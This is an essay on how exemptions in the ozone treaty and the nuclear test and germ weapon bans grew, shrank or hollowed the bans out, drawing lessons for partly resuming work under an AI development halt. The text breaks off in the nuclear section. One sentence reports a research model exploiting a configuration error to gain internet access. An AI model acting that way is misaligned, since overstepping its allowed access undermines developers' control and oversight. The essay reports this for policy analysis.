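# Exemptions in past technology bans and what they suggest for partly resuming AI development

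## What is an exemption in a technology ban, and when has it crept?

An exemption in a technology ban is a rule that permits some activity the ban would otherwise forbid. International agreements on dangerous technologies usually contain a few. Governments that agreed to stop making ozone-destroying gases went on allowing them in asthma inhalers. The United States and the Soviet Union capped the size of their nuclear weapon tests, then wrote a separate treaty for nuclear explosions with a civil purpose, such as excavation. The treaty against germ weapons permits vaccine research. Some of these exemptions shrank and then ended, while others grew or let a state keep the capability the ban was meant to eliminate.

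Artificial intelligence raises the same problem. Suppose a halt on building more powerful AI systems is in force, and someone asks to restart one part of the work, such as a hospital group that wants a better model for reading scans, or safety researchers who say they can't learn to control new systems without training some. Refusing would give up real benefits. But granting the request might do no harm or might bring back most of what the halt had stopped, and whoever decides must do so without knowing which. No AI halt has yet lasted long enough for anyone to learn much about this, so we look at older bans.

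A halt here is a binding or voluntary stop to a defined class of AI development, and a pause is a halt meant to be temporary. Companies have already tried short pauses. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, stopped training its most capable models in September 2026 after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It restarted on 1 October with tighter security and internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

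Partial resumption means restarting some of the halted work while the rest stays stopped, which is different from loosening the halt for everybody. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines a treaty that caps the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, and uses "relaxation condition" for whatever must be true before the cap is raised. Raising the cap far enough ends the treaty. An exemption keeps the cap in place but lets particular work exceed it. Governments can grant one if they believe that work is tolerable while the danger remains, but to relax the cap they have to believe that the danger has fallen. Exemptions also have a much longer record to study. Finke reviewed the ending provisions of a range of arms control and environmental treaties and found none that set criteria for deciding that a treaty had achieved its purpose.

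### Some AI vocabulary

An AI model is a very long list of numbers called parameters, and training adjusts them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters. Pre-training comes first: the developer runs the model over huge datasets until it picks up general patterns. Post-training is any training after that, for instance to make the model follow instructions or write better code. Inference is using the model without changing its parameters, as when a chatbot answers a question.

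Training and inference both use compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres and electricity needed to run them. The usual unit for the size of a training run is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one step of arithmetic. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a 4 followed by 24 zeros. The H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, performs just under 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, so one chip would need well over a century. A thousand chips running at half their peak would need about three months. A compute threshold is a limit in FLOP above which a rule bans a training run or requires approval for it.

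The vocabulary matters because a halt on "AI development" could stop some of these activities and not others. For example, if a halt covers only training, companies don't need an exemption to keep a chatbot running.

### What the three older bans forbid

The Montreal Protocol controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer. At first it covered mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and halons, and it now covers nearly 100 substances. Governments adopted it on 16 September 1987, and it took effect on 1 January 1989. It requires countries to cut production and consumption in steps. *The Montreal Protocol*, an overview by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), notes that developed and developing countries follow different timetables. The last step for CFCs in developed countries took effect on 1 January 1996.

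A series of treaties has restricted nuclear testing, each banning something the earlier ones allowed. The first, signed on 5 August 1963 and in force that October, bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. As the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans* explains, it allows underground tests as long as the radioactive debris stays inside the testing country's territory. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 3 July 1974 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT), but it didn't come into force until December 1990. A companion treaty of 1976 set the same limit on individual explosions for peaceful purposes. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, open for signature since 24 September 1996, bans any nuclear explosion anywhere. It is still not in force, according to the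 NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026).

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. The ban covers germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful ...", as worded on the UN disarmament office (UNODA) page *Biological Weapons Convention*. The convention uses this test, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion, instead of a list of banned germs.

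### Four ways to permit something under a ban

These treaties let activity through in four different ways.

1. A quantity granted on application. A government asks the members of the Montreal Protocol for a certain number of tonnes of CFCs for inhalers next year, and they say yes, no or less.
2. A permitted purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax under the Biological Weapons Convention if it is testing a vaccine and grows no more than the testing justifies.
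3. A threshold below which nothing is forbidden. Under the 1974 treaty a weapon test of 140 kilotons was lawful underground and one of 160 was not.
4. A definition that leaves the activity outside the ban. UNEP's *Article 1*, the Montreal Protocol's list of definitions, counts "production" only after subtracting whatever a country destroys by approved methods and whatever its factories use up entirely as feedstock for other chemicals.

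It makes sense to study all four, including thresholds and definitions, because a government that wants to go on doing something dangerous will accept any of them. A lawyer might say that thresholds and definitions aren't exemptions, since the ban never covered the activity in the first place, and that is fair as a point of drafting.

What separates them in practice is who has to do the work. A government that wants a quantity has to come back and argue for it. The Protocol's test for an essential-use exemption, which UNEP's *Handbook on Essential Use Nominations* (2005) reproduces, demands that the use be necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society, and that no technically and economically feasible alternative exist that is acceptable for health and the environment. Companies can't apply; only governments can. What they get is a specific amount of a specific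 substance for a specific period, so if nobody does anything the permission runs out. (Methyl bromide, a farm fumigant, has its own critical-use exemption with a softer test, based partly on market disruption.)

A permitted purpose has the opposite default. Nobody has to apply, no quantity is recorded, and the permission lasts as long as the treaty. A threshold allows any activity that measures below a set limit, whatever its purpose. A definition can keep an activity out of the official figures. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, for instance, forbids nuclear explosions. It is usually read as allowing subcritical tests, in which scientists shock nuclear material with chemical explosive, because these don't start a self-sustaining chain reaction and so don't count as nuclear explosions.

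One agreement can combine several of these. Scher and colleagues' draft AI treaty exempts training runs below a size threshold, lets a technical body authorise larger ones for medical technology and other listed uses, and leaves prompting (giving a finished model better instructions) out of its definition of restricted methods.

### Creep and hollowing out

Exemption creep is growth in an exemption's quantity, permitted purposes or duration beyond what was first granted. A ban is hollowed out when the exempt activity produces much of the capability or harm the ban was meant to prevent, whether or not the exemption has grown. People tend to treat these as the same problem, and I think this causes most of the confusion about exemptions.

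Four measures distinguish them. The first three measure creep: the exempt quantity compared with the baseline (the level of activity in a reference year before the ban), the number of permitted purposes, and the duration, including renewals. A patient non-expert could usually work these out from the public record. The fourth is whether the exempt work yields the forbidden capability, which takes an expert to judge.

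A hypothetical example shows how far the measures can diverge. Suppose a treaty bans test firings of large rocket motors to stop anyone from developing new long-range missiles. Its members carried out 1,000 firings in the year before the ban. The treaty has two exemptions. One lets weather researchers fire an old motor whose behaviour is already known. The other lets engineers test new motors for civil space launches. Assume also that a new missile motor takes about 20 test firings to perfect, and that a motor good enough for a civil launcher is good enough for a missile.

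| Measure | Weather exemption | Launcher exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Firings a year (baseline 1,000) | 10 at first, 60 now | 5 at first, 5 now |
| Permitted purposes | 1 at first, 3 now | 1 throughout |
| Duration | Granted for 3 years, now in year 9 | Granted for 10 years, now at the end of year 4 |
| Forbidden capability | None gained | 20 firings done, new missile motor ready |

The weather exemption has crept by every measure, and its quantity is now six times what it was. It is still 6 percent of the baseline and has brought nobody closer to a missile, so the ban still works. The launcher exemption has made the ban completely ineffective, even though it is half a percent of the baseline and hasn't changed since the members granted it.

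Which of these to worry about depends on the kind of harm. Ozone damage grows with each tonne of CFCs released, so the quantity is most of what you need to know. But a few good experiments may be enough to develop a weapon design. When the White House presented the treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions in 1976, it acknowledged "no essential distinction" between the technology of a peaceful nuclear device and that of a weapon (Ford Library, *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*). Counting such explosions against a baseline would be a poor measure of what the people setting them off had learned.

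An AI exemption can grow even if its wording stays the same, because companies gain compute and learn to do more with each FLOP. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of how a regulator might slow an AI company down, assumes that the company's compute doubles every six months. If an exemption reserved 5 percent of the company's current compute for safety research, after one year that 5 percent would equal 20 percent of all the compute it had at the start. Setting the exemption at a fixed number of FLOP would prevent this, but developers would still find more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued through a halt, after two years a training run at the permitted limit would match one that had needed nine times the compute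 when the halt began. Their draft restricts research on training methods partly for this reason.

### Using an exemption and cheating under its cover

Creep happens within the rules. For example, a government causes creep when it asks for more tonnes, gets them and uses them as agreed. A violation is activity that the exemption does not permit, whatever the violator calls it. A rough way to tell them apart is to ask whether the activity would still be lawful if everyone knew all the facts about it. A laboratory that grows a pathogen to test a vaccine would pass this test, but a laboratory that grows far more than any vaccine trial could use and records it as vaccine work would fail.

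Violations of a ban don't count as exemption creep, even when they are large. Illegal trade made up 20 percent of the global trade in CFCs by the late 1990s, according to *International regulation of ozone and climate under the Montreal Protocol*, a page by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. A smuggled tonne harms the ozone layer as much as an exempt one, but stopping it takes customs officers rather than the redrafting that a badly drawn exemption needs.

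Under a total ban, an inspector who finds the banned thing has found a violation. Once an exemption exists, what the inspector finds may be legal, so they have to work out what it is for. An exemption's distinguishability is how easily an outsider can do this. Gan compares two versions of an AI pause. In one, all compute goes to serving customers, and an observer has to confirm that none of it trains or improves models. In the other, the compute freed by stopping capability research (work on making models more powerful) goes to safety research. The observer then has to confirm that dedicated capability research has stopped and that the compute labelled "safety" really is used for safety research, which is much harder to see from outside a data centre.

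A partial permission may not work in practice if nobody can separate what is allowed from what is banned. In 2026 the US Commerce Department suspended access to two models made by Anthropic, another leading AI company, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Americans were still allowed to use the models. But *The Law of Stop* (2026) recounts that Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

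## Why did one ozone exemption close while others stayed open?

The Montreal Protocol's exemptions have had very different outcomes. Inhaler companies have done without new CFCs since about 2015. Requests for methyl bromide for farming fell from nearly 19,000 tonnes a year to under three over two decades. But governments have never limited the amounts allowed for two other uses, which both continue today: fumigating traded goods against pests with methyl bromide, and making banned chemicals as feedstock (material that a factory uses up in making something else).

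Differences between the chemicals only partly explain why one exemption closed while others stayed open, because methyl bromide alone falls under three of the four rules. Canada prohibited making, importing or exporting it from 1 January 2005. Health Canada (2024) lists the uses that stayed lawful: quarantine and pre-shipment fumigation, critical uses, emergency uses, and non-pesticide uses such as feedstock. Twenty years later, a single strawberry nursery was Canada's only remaining critical use, while quarantine fumigation still had no limit under the treaty. The gas, country and starting date were the same for both uses, so the difference must come largely from the rules and from who had an interest in them.

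### Inhalers

A metered-dose inhaler is a small pressurised can that sprays a fixed dose of medicine into the lungs, formerly propelled by a CFC. In Copenhagen in 1992, the parties (the Protocol's member governments) set the 1996 end date for CFCs in developed countries and adopted Decision IV/25, the rule for exceptions. The Roman numeral in a decision's name is the number of the annual meeting that adopted it.

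The test in Decision IV/25 has two parts. First, society must need the use and have no acceptable alternative. Second, governments may allow new CFCs for that use only if users have taken every economically feasible step to cut the use and its emissions, and only if stockpiled or recycled CFCs can't meet the need. Asthma isn't going away, so the medical need alone could have justified an exemption for a very long time. But under the second part, governments also had to decide whether meeting that need required any new CFCs that year.

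The application process set out in UNEP's handbook took about a year. In the autumn an inhaler company applied to its own government. If the government agreed, it sent a nomination to the treaty's secretariat by 31 January, stating the quantity it wanted and naming experts who could answer questions. The secretariat passed the nomination to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), a standing body of experts, which did not evaluate nominations without a stated quantity. TEAP gave the nomination to a specialist committee, whose members questioned the government's experts and sometimes visited the factories. By 30 April TEAP either recommended the nomination or reported that it could not. A working group of the parties discussed the result in June or July, and in the autumn the parties decided, sometimes attaching conditions. The government could then authorise the company to buy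 the gas, but the company still had to find somebody willing to make it. Once the parties had granted an exemption, TEAP reviewed the quantity every year and, every second year, whether the use was still essential.

By 2005 TEAP had recommended only a few uses for exemption: inhalers, some cleaning and bonding work on the Space Shuttle's rocket motors, laboratory and analytical work, and one firefighting gas in Russia. It had rejected the servicing of refrigeration equipment and certain other medical aerosols. In an emergency, the secretariat could approve a use between meetings after consulting TEAP, but only up to 20 tonnes.

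The stock condition also helped block exemptions. Governments asked for exemptions for halons, a family of firefighting gases, for 1994 and 1995. The parties set the permitted amount at zero both times, reasoning that substitutes existed for most applications and that banked and recycled halon could cover the rest. Halon use continued after these refusals, but users have had to rely on that finite supply. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026), which reports on environmental treaty meetings, lists halon 1301 in civil aviation among the issues before the parties' working group this year, and TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026) includes an updated date for when the supply will run out.

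Annual review doesn't close an exemption by itself. A company with permission to sell a profitable product has every reason to apply again, and for years companies did. The parties responded by making each renewal harder than the last:

- In 1996, under Decision VIII/10, governments had to ask applicants to show that they were developing CFC-free inhalers or helping others to. Applicants also had to report in confidence how much they were spending on it, and to help teach doctors and patients about the alternatives.
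- In 1997, under Decision IX/19, every developed country that wanted CFCs for inhalers had to file a national or regional transition strategy by 31 January 1999.
- In 2000, under Decision XII/2, a CFC inhaler approved after the end of that year no longer counted as essential unless that particular product passed the test itself. If a country declared an ingredient non-essential at home, the secretariat put it on a public list and exporters had to cut their requests to match.
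- In 2003, under Decision XV/5, the parties set a deadline. After the start of their 2005 meeting, no developed country would get any CFCs for essential uses unless it had filed a plan with a specific date on which it would stop asking for them for inhalers containing only salbutamol, the common asthma reliever.

I think Decision XV/5 matters most here because it changed what a government had to prove. Until then, a country kept its exemption as long as nobody could show that the alternatives were good enough. Afterwards, it got no exemption unless it said when it would stop. For inhalers with other ingredients, the parties made the weaker request for dates "as soon as practicable". The Ozone Secretariat's *Review of essential-use decisions* (2008) records that in 2005 they went further and asked when each government would propose regulations declaring most of those inhalers non-essential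 as well. In the same decision, the parties told governments to ensure that no manufacturer held more than one year's supply of CFCs.

Inhalers worldwide used about 10,000 tonnes of CFCs at their peak in 1997 and about 300 tonnes in 2013, according to EFCTC's *Succes for the Replacement of CFCs by HFCs in Pharmaceutical Aerosols*. EFCTC represents European makers of the replacement gases, but its account comes from the 2014 report of the treaty's own medical committee. These totals include inhalers made in developing countries, which needed no exemption until their own deadline in 2010, so the exempt quantity in the early years was smaller. The inhaler industry expected 2015 to be the last year of exemptions. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Exemptions for Essential Uses of Chlorofluorocarbons for Metered-Dose Inhalers*, updated in January 2026, confirms that all former essential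 uses have moved to ozone-safe alternatives. In that sense the exemption closed because the uses ran out, though US law still lets a company apply for an essential use that meets the Decision IV/25 criteria.

Even the exemption that closed, the best controlled in the treaty, lasted longer than forecast. When the parties adopted Decision IX/19, TEAP thought most of the switch away from CFCs in developed countries might happen by 2000, with minimal need for CFCs by 2005. The parties granted the last exemptions about ten years after 2005, though by then they covered a smaller quantity of CFCs and a narrower set of uses.

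The substitutes were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage the ozone layer. One compound, HFC-134a, made up about 95 percent of the gas in the new inhalers, and by 2014 companies were making some 630 million HFC inhalers a year. A substitute on the market was necessary for the exemption to close, but it clearly wasn't enough to make everyone stop applying. The first CFC-free inhaler was already on sale in some countries by the end of 1996, with others expected within three years, yet in 2002 the parties were still recording their concern at the slow transition in some countries. It is hard to establish from a single case how much the deadlines helped close the exemption, as opposed to companies gradually reformulating one drug after another.

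Governments feared that patients would lose a familiar, cheap inhaler and have to buy a newer one from whoever owned the rights. In 1996 the parties asked TEAP to look at patients who could get neither a CFC inhaler nor an affordable alternative. A year later they noted that some countries might not convert as soon as they wished unless independent manufacturers could license the CFC-free technology.

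The United States and other countries applied for exemptions partly to protect people with low incomes and no insurance. DeCanio and Norman (2007), in *Economics of ‘Essential Use Exemptions’ for Metered-dose Inhalers under the Montreal Protocol*, examined the consequences of granting or refusing them. They concluded that available government policies and private programmes made it economically feasible to end CFC inhalers without compromising the treatment of existing patients. Their argument separates the need for affordable treatment from the need for CFCs, which the applications had combined. Patients who can't afford the new inhaler can be helped to pay for it without anyone making more CFCs. This seems right, but a programme can be available without every eligible patient being enrolled in it, so the conclusion supports closing the exemption more than it supports any claim that nobody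 paid more.

The HFC inhalers that replaced CFC inhalers have 90 percent less climate impact, according to EFCTC, but HFCs are still powerful greenhouse gases. Under the 2016 Kigali Amendment, the parties committed to cutting HFC use by 80 percent by 2047. A 2014 European Union regulation exempted HFC medical aerosols from its sales bans, so inhalers have needed special treatment under restrictions on CFCs and then on HFCs. The parties' working group was discussing inhaler propellants again in 2026.

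Laboratories got their exemption under the same Decision IV/25 but on easier terms. The parties granted it globally, so no government had to nominate a quantity for each user. They granted it for 1996 and 1997, later extended it to the end of 2005, and then kept extending it. They also narrowed it, and from 2002 laboratories could no longer use it for testing water for oil and grease, testing tar in road-paving materials, or forensic fingerprinting. TEAP was still reporting on the exemption in 2026.

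### Methyl bromide for critical uses

Growers put methyl bromide into the soil before planting to kill pests, weeds and diseases, especially for strawberries and tomatoes. Experts first estimated that it destroys 0.7 times as much ozone as the same weight of CFC-11, a common CFC, and lowered the estimate to 0.4 in 1997. In the mid-1990s, scientists calculated that ending its use by 2001 would do more for the ozone layer than any other step then available (Gareau, 2010, *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*). Developed countries agreed to cut production and consumption by 25 percent in 1999, 50 percent in 2001, 70 percent in 2003 and 100 percent in 2005.

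The parties wrote the methyl bromide exemption, Decision IX/6, at the same 1997 Montreal meeting where they demanded transition strategies from countries using the inhaler exemption. Under the test reproduced in EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, a use is critical if the nominating government determines both that losing methyl bromide would cause "a significant market disruption" and that the user has no technically and economically feasible alternative suited to the crops and circumstances of the nomination.

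Decision IX/6 was looser than Decision IV/25 in several ways. It based need on the market rather than on society, and it let the government that wanted the exemption make that finding itself. An alternative that worked well elsewhere also didn't count against an applicant whose soil or climate was different. But Decision IX/6 still kept the condition about existing stocks and added one about research into alternatives. TEAP's methyl bromide committee could also recommend less than a government had asked for when it judged that alternatives were available.

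The United States was the largest user of methyl bromide. Under the looser test, its exemption for 2005, the first year of the complete ban, was a quarter larger than the total it had been allowed to produce and import in 2004. Its baseline was its 1991 consumption, about 25,500 tonnes according to EPA's *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*. In 2003 and 2004 it could produce and import 30 percent of that, or about 7,650 tonnes a year. In 2005 the limit fell to zero except for critical uses, for which the parties authorised 37 percent of the baseline. TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2024) gives the exact figure as 9,553 tonnes.

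That comparison is fair, but the 9,553 tonnes were an allowance for use, and some of the gas could come from storage. American companies produced or imported 7,613 tonnes for critical uses in 2005, which is 29.9 percent of the baseline and just under the old limit. New supply therefore hardly changed when the ban began, even though it was supposed to stop that year.

What happened afterwards looks much better:

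| Year | US critical uses authorised (tonnes) | Share of US baseline | All developed countries (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,553 | 37% | 16,050 |
| 2006 | 8,082 | 32% | 13,418 |
| 2007 | 6,749 | 26% | 9,161 |
| 2009 | 4,262 | 16.7% | 5,255 |
| 2011 | 2,055 | 8.1% | 2,343 |
| 2013 | 562 | 2.2% | 611 |
| 2016 | 235 | 0.9% | 270 |
| 2017 | 0 | 0% | 35 |

The American exemption stayed above the old 30 percent limit for two years and then fell every year until it ended. Most of this decline seems to have come from smaller American requests rather than cuts by TEAP's committee. The requests fell from 39 percent of the baseline for 2005 to 2.5 percent for 2013, and by EPA's count in 2008, the United States had received about 90 percent of what it asked for. EPA attributes the decline partly to alternatives reaching the market.

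Procedural rules also put some pressure on exemptions. At an extraordinary meeting in 2004, the parties told every government with a critical-use exemption to file a strategy for phasing out its critical uses. Each strategy had to aim, among other things, to avoid any increase in consumption except in unforeseen circumstances. When a government applied again the following year, the committee started from the last approved amount. Under these rules, a grower could get a renewal fairly easily but had difficulty getting a larger exemption.

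#### What the stocks hide

Decision IX/6 forbids new production if existing stocks can meet the need. In 2004, US companies held 12,994 tonnes of methyl bromide, more than the entire American exemption for 2005, but the parties still granted the exemption. According to TEAP, a stockpile may not be usable because trade needs some working inventory, its private owners may not want to sell to critical users, or national law may prevent a transfer. These are reasonable points, but the inhaler rules dealt with the same difficulty much more firmly, by limiting each manufacturer to a year's supply and telling governments to take stocks into account before asking for more.

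Company stocks had fallen by about 3,000 tonnes, to 9,974 tonnes, in the 2005 count. Withdrawals of that size make the falling exemptions harder to interpret, because a smaller request may mean that growers have switched to something else or that they are using up stockpiled gas. For this reason, TEAP warns against treating the decline in exemptions as direct evidence that growers adopted alternatives.

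Stocks are still a problem even though the exemptions have ended. Only governments that apply for critical uses have to report their stocks, and nobody has to report gas left over in developing countries from before their own 2015 deadline. TEAP thinks unreported stocks may total roughly 1,000 tonnes, about 350 times the last quantity any government requested. Some users may therefore never have switched to alternatives, and may apply for exemptions once their stocks run out.

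#### Gareau's objection

Gareau, a sociologist, thinks the methyl bromide exemption changed what the treaty protected. Governments had considered whether society needed each use of CFCs, but for methyl bromide they considered whether particular growers would lose market share. His main evidence is the dispute over American strawberries and tomatoes. In 2003 the methyl bromide committee reported that alternatives were technically and economically viable for all uses in both crops. The United States responded with studies of particular growing sites and an estimate of market disruption by economists at the University of California, Davis, whom the California Strawberry Commission helped fund. Those studies found that some American growers would lose market share to competitors. Other economists, including DeCanio and Norman, found that ending the use was efficient for society as a whole, but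 the exemption test did not take that into account.

When the other parties declined to approve the American request at their 2003 meeting in Nairobi, the US delegation warned that refusal could "shatter the fragile coalition within the United States" that supported such agreements. Gareau reads this as a threat to leave the Protocol. The parties approved the 9,553 tonnes in 2004. The Nairobi meeting also produced Decision XV/5, with its hard deadline for salbutamol inhalers, so governments were tightening one exemption while under pressure to loosen the other.

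Gareau also points to who stood to gain. The biggest CFC producers profited from the ban because they could sell the substitutes. Methyl bromide producers made no substitutes, yet they sat on the methyl bromide committee from the beginning. Jonathan Banks, its co-chair, said the industry had no business interest in alternatives. Leaders of the process reported obstruction of a kind they had once expected from CFC producers but never encountered from them.

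The obvious reply is that the quantities fell regardless. Gareau was writing in 2010, when the United States still had more than 3,000 tonnes authorised for the year, and he expected future phase-outs of this kind to be sluggish at best. Seven years later the American exemption was gone. All the critical uses that the parties authorised for the United States from 2005 to 2016 add up to about 41,900 tonnes, equal to roughly 20 months of American consumption at the 1991 rate. Spread over twelve years, this is a significant delay and a significant amount of damage. It is also a long way from a ban that failed. (Gareau's figures are a little too gloomy in places: he puts the American share of all critical uses above 90 percent by 2009, whereas TEAP's table gives 81 percent.)

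Both sides seem partly right. The market test allowed uses that would probably have failed under Decision IV/25, in far larger amounts, and the country with the most to lose could push its request through. But governments still had to apply every year for a stated quantity. The loose test delayed the phase-out by years and increased the tonnage used, without making the exemption permanent.

#### The last few tonnes

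Some small exemptions lasted for years. The parties approved 29.8 tonnes for Australia in 2015 and 29 tonnes in 2023. They approved 5.261 tonnes for Canada every year from 2015 to 2020. Canada's gas went to a nursery on Prince Edward Island that grows strawberry runners, the young plants that other farms buy. The exemption continued because the island's government was worried about groundwater and would not accept the main chemical alternatives.

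Canada asked for 2.85 tonnes of methyl bromide for 2025, 26 percent less than the year before. This was the only nomination submitted in 2024, and the Ozone Secretariat records that the parties approved it in full. Canada planned to stop asking by 2026. In June 2025 its pesticide regulator cancelled the use of methyl bromide on soil before planting, according to Farms.com's *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025). TEAP published its 2024 assessment of critical uses as a separate volume, but the four volumes of its 2026 report include no such assessment, which suggests that no government applied this year. If so, the critical-use exemption has in practice closed too, two decades after the ban was due to take full effect in developed countries.

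### Quarantine and pre-shipment fumigation

Exporters and port authorities also use methyl bromide on traded goods, so that timber or grain doesn't carry insects from one country to another. The parties left this use out of the ban. No government has to nominate it, no committee has to recommend it, and it has no expiry date. EPA describes the permitted amount as "an unspecified quantity".

According to government reports, the world had eliminated over 99 percent of its methyl bromide consumption for non-exempt uses by the end of 2022. Almost all the methyl bromide that people still lawfully consume as a fumigant is therefore for quarantine or pre-shipment. A tonne does the same damage to the ozone layer whether it escapes from a shipping container or a strawberry field, but the treaty has no means of stopping quarantine and pre-shipment use from growing.

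There are serious reasons to leave quarantine use uncapped. An imported pest can devastate forests and crops, perhaps irreversibly. The importing country often decides how a shipment must be treated, so the exporter can't simply choose another method. Customs officers who find an infested cargo also can't wait a year for a committee to meet.

These are good reasons to permit the use, but weaker reasons to permit any amount of it forever. Asthma inhalers protected lives too, and their makers still had to name a quantity. For urgent cases, the secretariat could already approve small amounts for essential uses between meetings. There are also more alternatives than the open-ended rule suggests. TEAP's 2026 report covers several other fumigants that countries are evaluating or already using in place of methyl bromide, including phosphine, sulfuryl fluoride and ethyl formate. It also covers heat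 and cold treatment, irradiation, and stripping the bark from timber. An applicant under Decision IV/25 or IX/6 would have to explain why none of these would do, while a quarantine user doesn't have to explain anything to the other parties.

Weak record-keeping adds to the problem. TEAP found that some governments have no formal way to account for their stocks, some aren't sure whether the gas they hold is for quarantine or for controlled uses, and some don't realise they must report exempt uses. The two kinds of use are easy to confuse because the gas is the same for both. An outsider would have a hard time finding out if people were diverting quarantine gas to farms, though TEAP does not allege that they are.

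Working practices also reflect the difference in pressure. All developed countries have stopped applying methyl bromide to soil from small disposable canisters, which are more dangerous for workers and probably leak more gas. TEAP notes with concern that China, Egypt, Jordan, India and Mexico are among the countries that still allow canisters for quarantine. The same contrast exists within Canada, where the regulator cancelled soil fumigation in 2025 but left methyl bromide lawful, with restrictions, in enclosed spaces such as warehouses and shipping containers.

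### Feedstock, and a case of real cheating

Feedstock use is not formally an exemption, because the treaty's definition of production leaves it out. The chemical reasoning was sound, since a molecule destroyed by a reaction inside a sealed plant never reaches the ozone layer.

But plants leak, and some also create unwanted gases. Suppose, as an invented example, that a factory makes 100,000 tonnes of a banned substance as feedstock and 2 percent of it escapes. That 2,000-tonne leak would be more than six times the amount used in all the world's inhalers in 2013, when companies still had to justify inhaler CFCs to an international committee. The other 98,000 tonnes would not count as production. If customers then wanted twice as much of the final product, the factory could double its output without asking anyone, which would also double the leak.

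Recent debate has centred on HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas. Factories produce it as a by-product when they make HCFC-22, a controlled refrigerant that is also an important feedstock for fluorine-based plastics. In 2025 the parties commissioned a report from TEAP on HFC-23 emissions. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) describes concerns at the parties' November 2026 meeting in Kigali that the emissions governments report don't match estimates from atmospheric monitoring. A coalition of campaign groups from seven countries told the same meeting that emissions from making fluorine chemicals were an emerging threat to the treaty's achievements, according to KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment*.

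The feedstock rule may not be to blame for the gap. A plant gives off HFC-23 whether its HCFC-22 goes into plastics or into air conditioners, and the gap could come from poor measurement or from plants that release the gas when they should destroy it. Still, it is telling that the campaigners asked for better monitoring, reporting and compliance but did not list a cap on feedstock among their priorities. After almost four decades, the debate is still about how much gas escapes, whereas the debate over inhalers had moved on to closing dates within eleven years of Decision IV/25.

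*Global nations commit to protect climate and ozone layer* (Shrestha, 2019) notes that CFC-11 emissions rose unexpectedly after 2012 and that the increase was discovered in 2018. Exempt use can't explain the rise, because inhalers took only about 300 tonnes of CFCs of every kind in 2013. The cause was illegal production, which no redrafting of Decision IV/25 would have prevented.

The ban did make the cheating easier to recognise. By 2012 hardly anyone had permission to make CFC-11 for a use that would release it, so when emissions rose, somebody had to explain where the gas was coming from. An unexpected rise in HFC-23 is much harder to interpret, because it could mean ordinary leakage from lawful plants, a fault in the equipment that destroys the gas, or false reporting, and nobody can tell which from an air sample. TEAP has a similar difficulty with methyl bromide, where leaks from old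 cylinders that nobody reported would make it hard to match the gas in the air to the amounts governments declare.

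## What did allowing peaceful nuclear explosions do to nuclear test limits?

Between 1961 and 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union carried out about 150 peaceful nuclear explosions, for civil purposes such as excavation and extracting gas from rock. Allowing them did little harm to the limits these two countries had accepted, mainly because both could still test weapons underground. It did more harm to the effort to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and it would have ruined a complete test ban. Even a single nuclear explosion set off to dig a canal can teach a government a great deal about making bombs, whereas the harm from ozone-depleting chemicals grows with the quantity released.

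### Why nobody can tell a civil explosive from a weapon

A typical nuclear explosive uses ordinary explosive to squeeze plutonium or highly enriched uranium until a chain reaction starts, whether it is at the bottom of a gas well or in a missile. *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* (Nordyke, 1998) describes the device used in the first Soviet civil explosion. A small fission stage set off a fusion stage, as in a hydrogen bomb.

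Designers at the weapons laboratories used what they knew about weapons to adapt nuclear explosives for civil work. Excavation needed an explosive that left little radioactive material behind, and gas wells needed one less than 20 centimetres wide. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for both civil explosives and weapons, saw in 1957 that the designs were too similar for it to declassify the civil ones. It therefore made the whole civil programme secret, according to the Department of Energy's history of the programme, *Plowshare Program*.

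What a government learns from a nuclear explosion depends on what it already knows. A country's first explosion shows whether its design works and how large the blast is. A country that has already run hundreds of tests learns much less from another, unless it is testing a new design and has instruments close enough to record how the device behaved.

An outsider could learn more about a nuclear device by looking inside it. Before 1963, American and Soviet negotiators considered allowing civil explosions on condition that the other side could inspect the device's internal design. Washington supporters of civil explosions saw that neither government was likely to agree to such inspections, so they asked for a quota of explosions instead. The National Academies recount that officials recognised a quota would contradict the aim of a complete test ban.

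### What each treaty permitted

The 1963 treaty has no special rule for civil explosions. The United States proposed one that would have let countries carry them out in the atmosphere if every party approved, but the Soviet delegation objected. The Americans dropped the proposal in return for an easier way to amend the treaty and an explicit right to withdraw. The treaty therefore allowed civil explosions on the same terms as weapon tests, which had to be underground and keep their debris inside the country.

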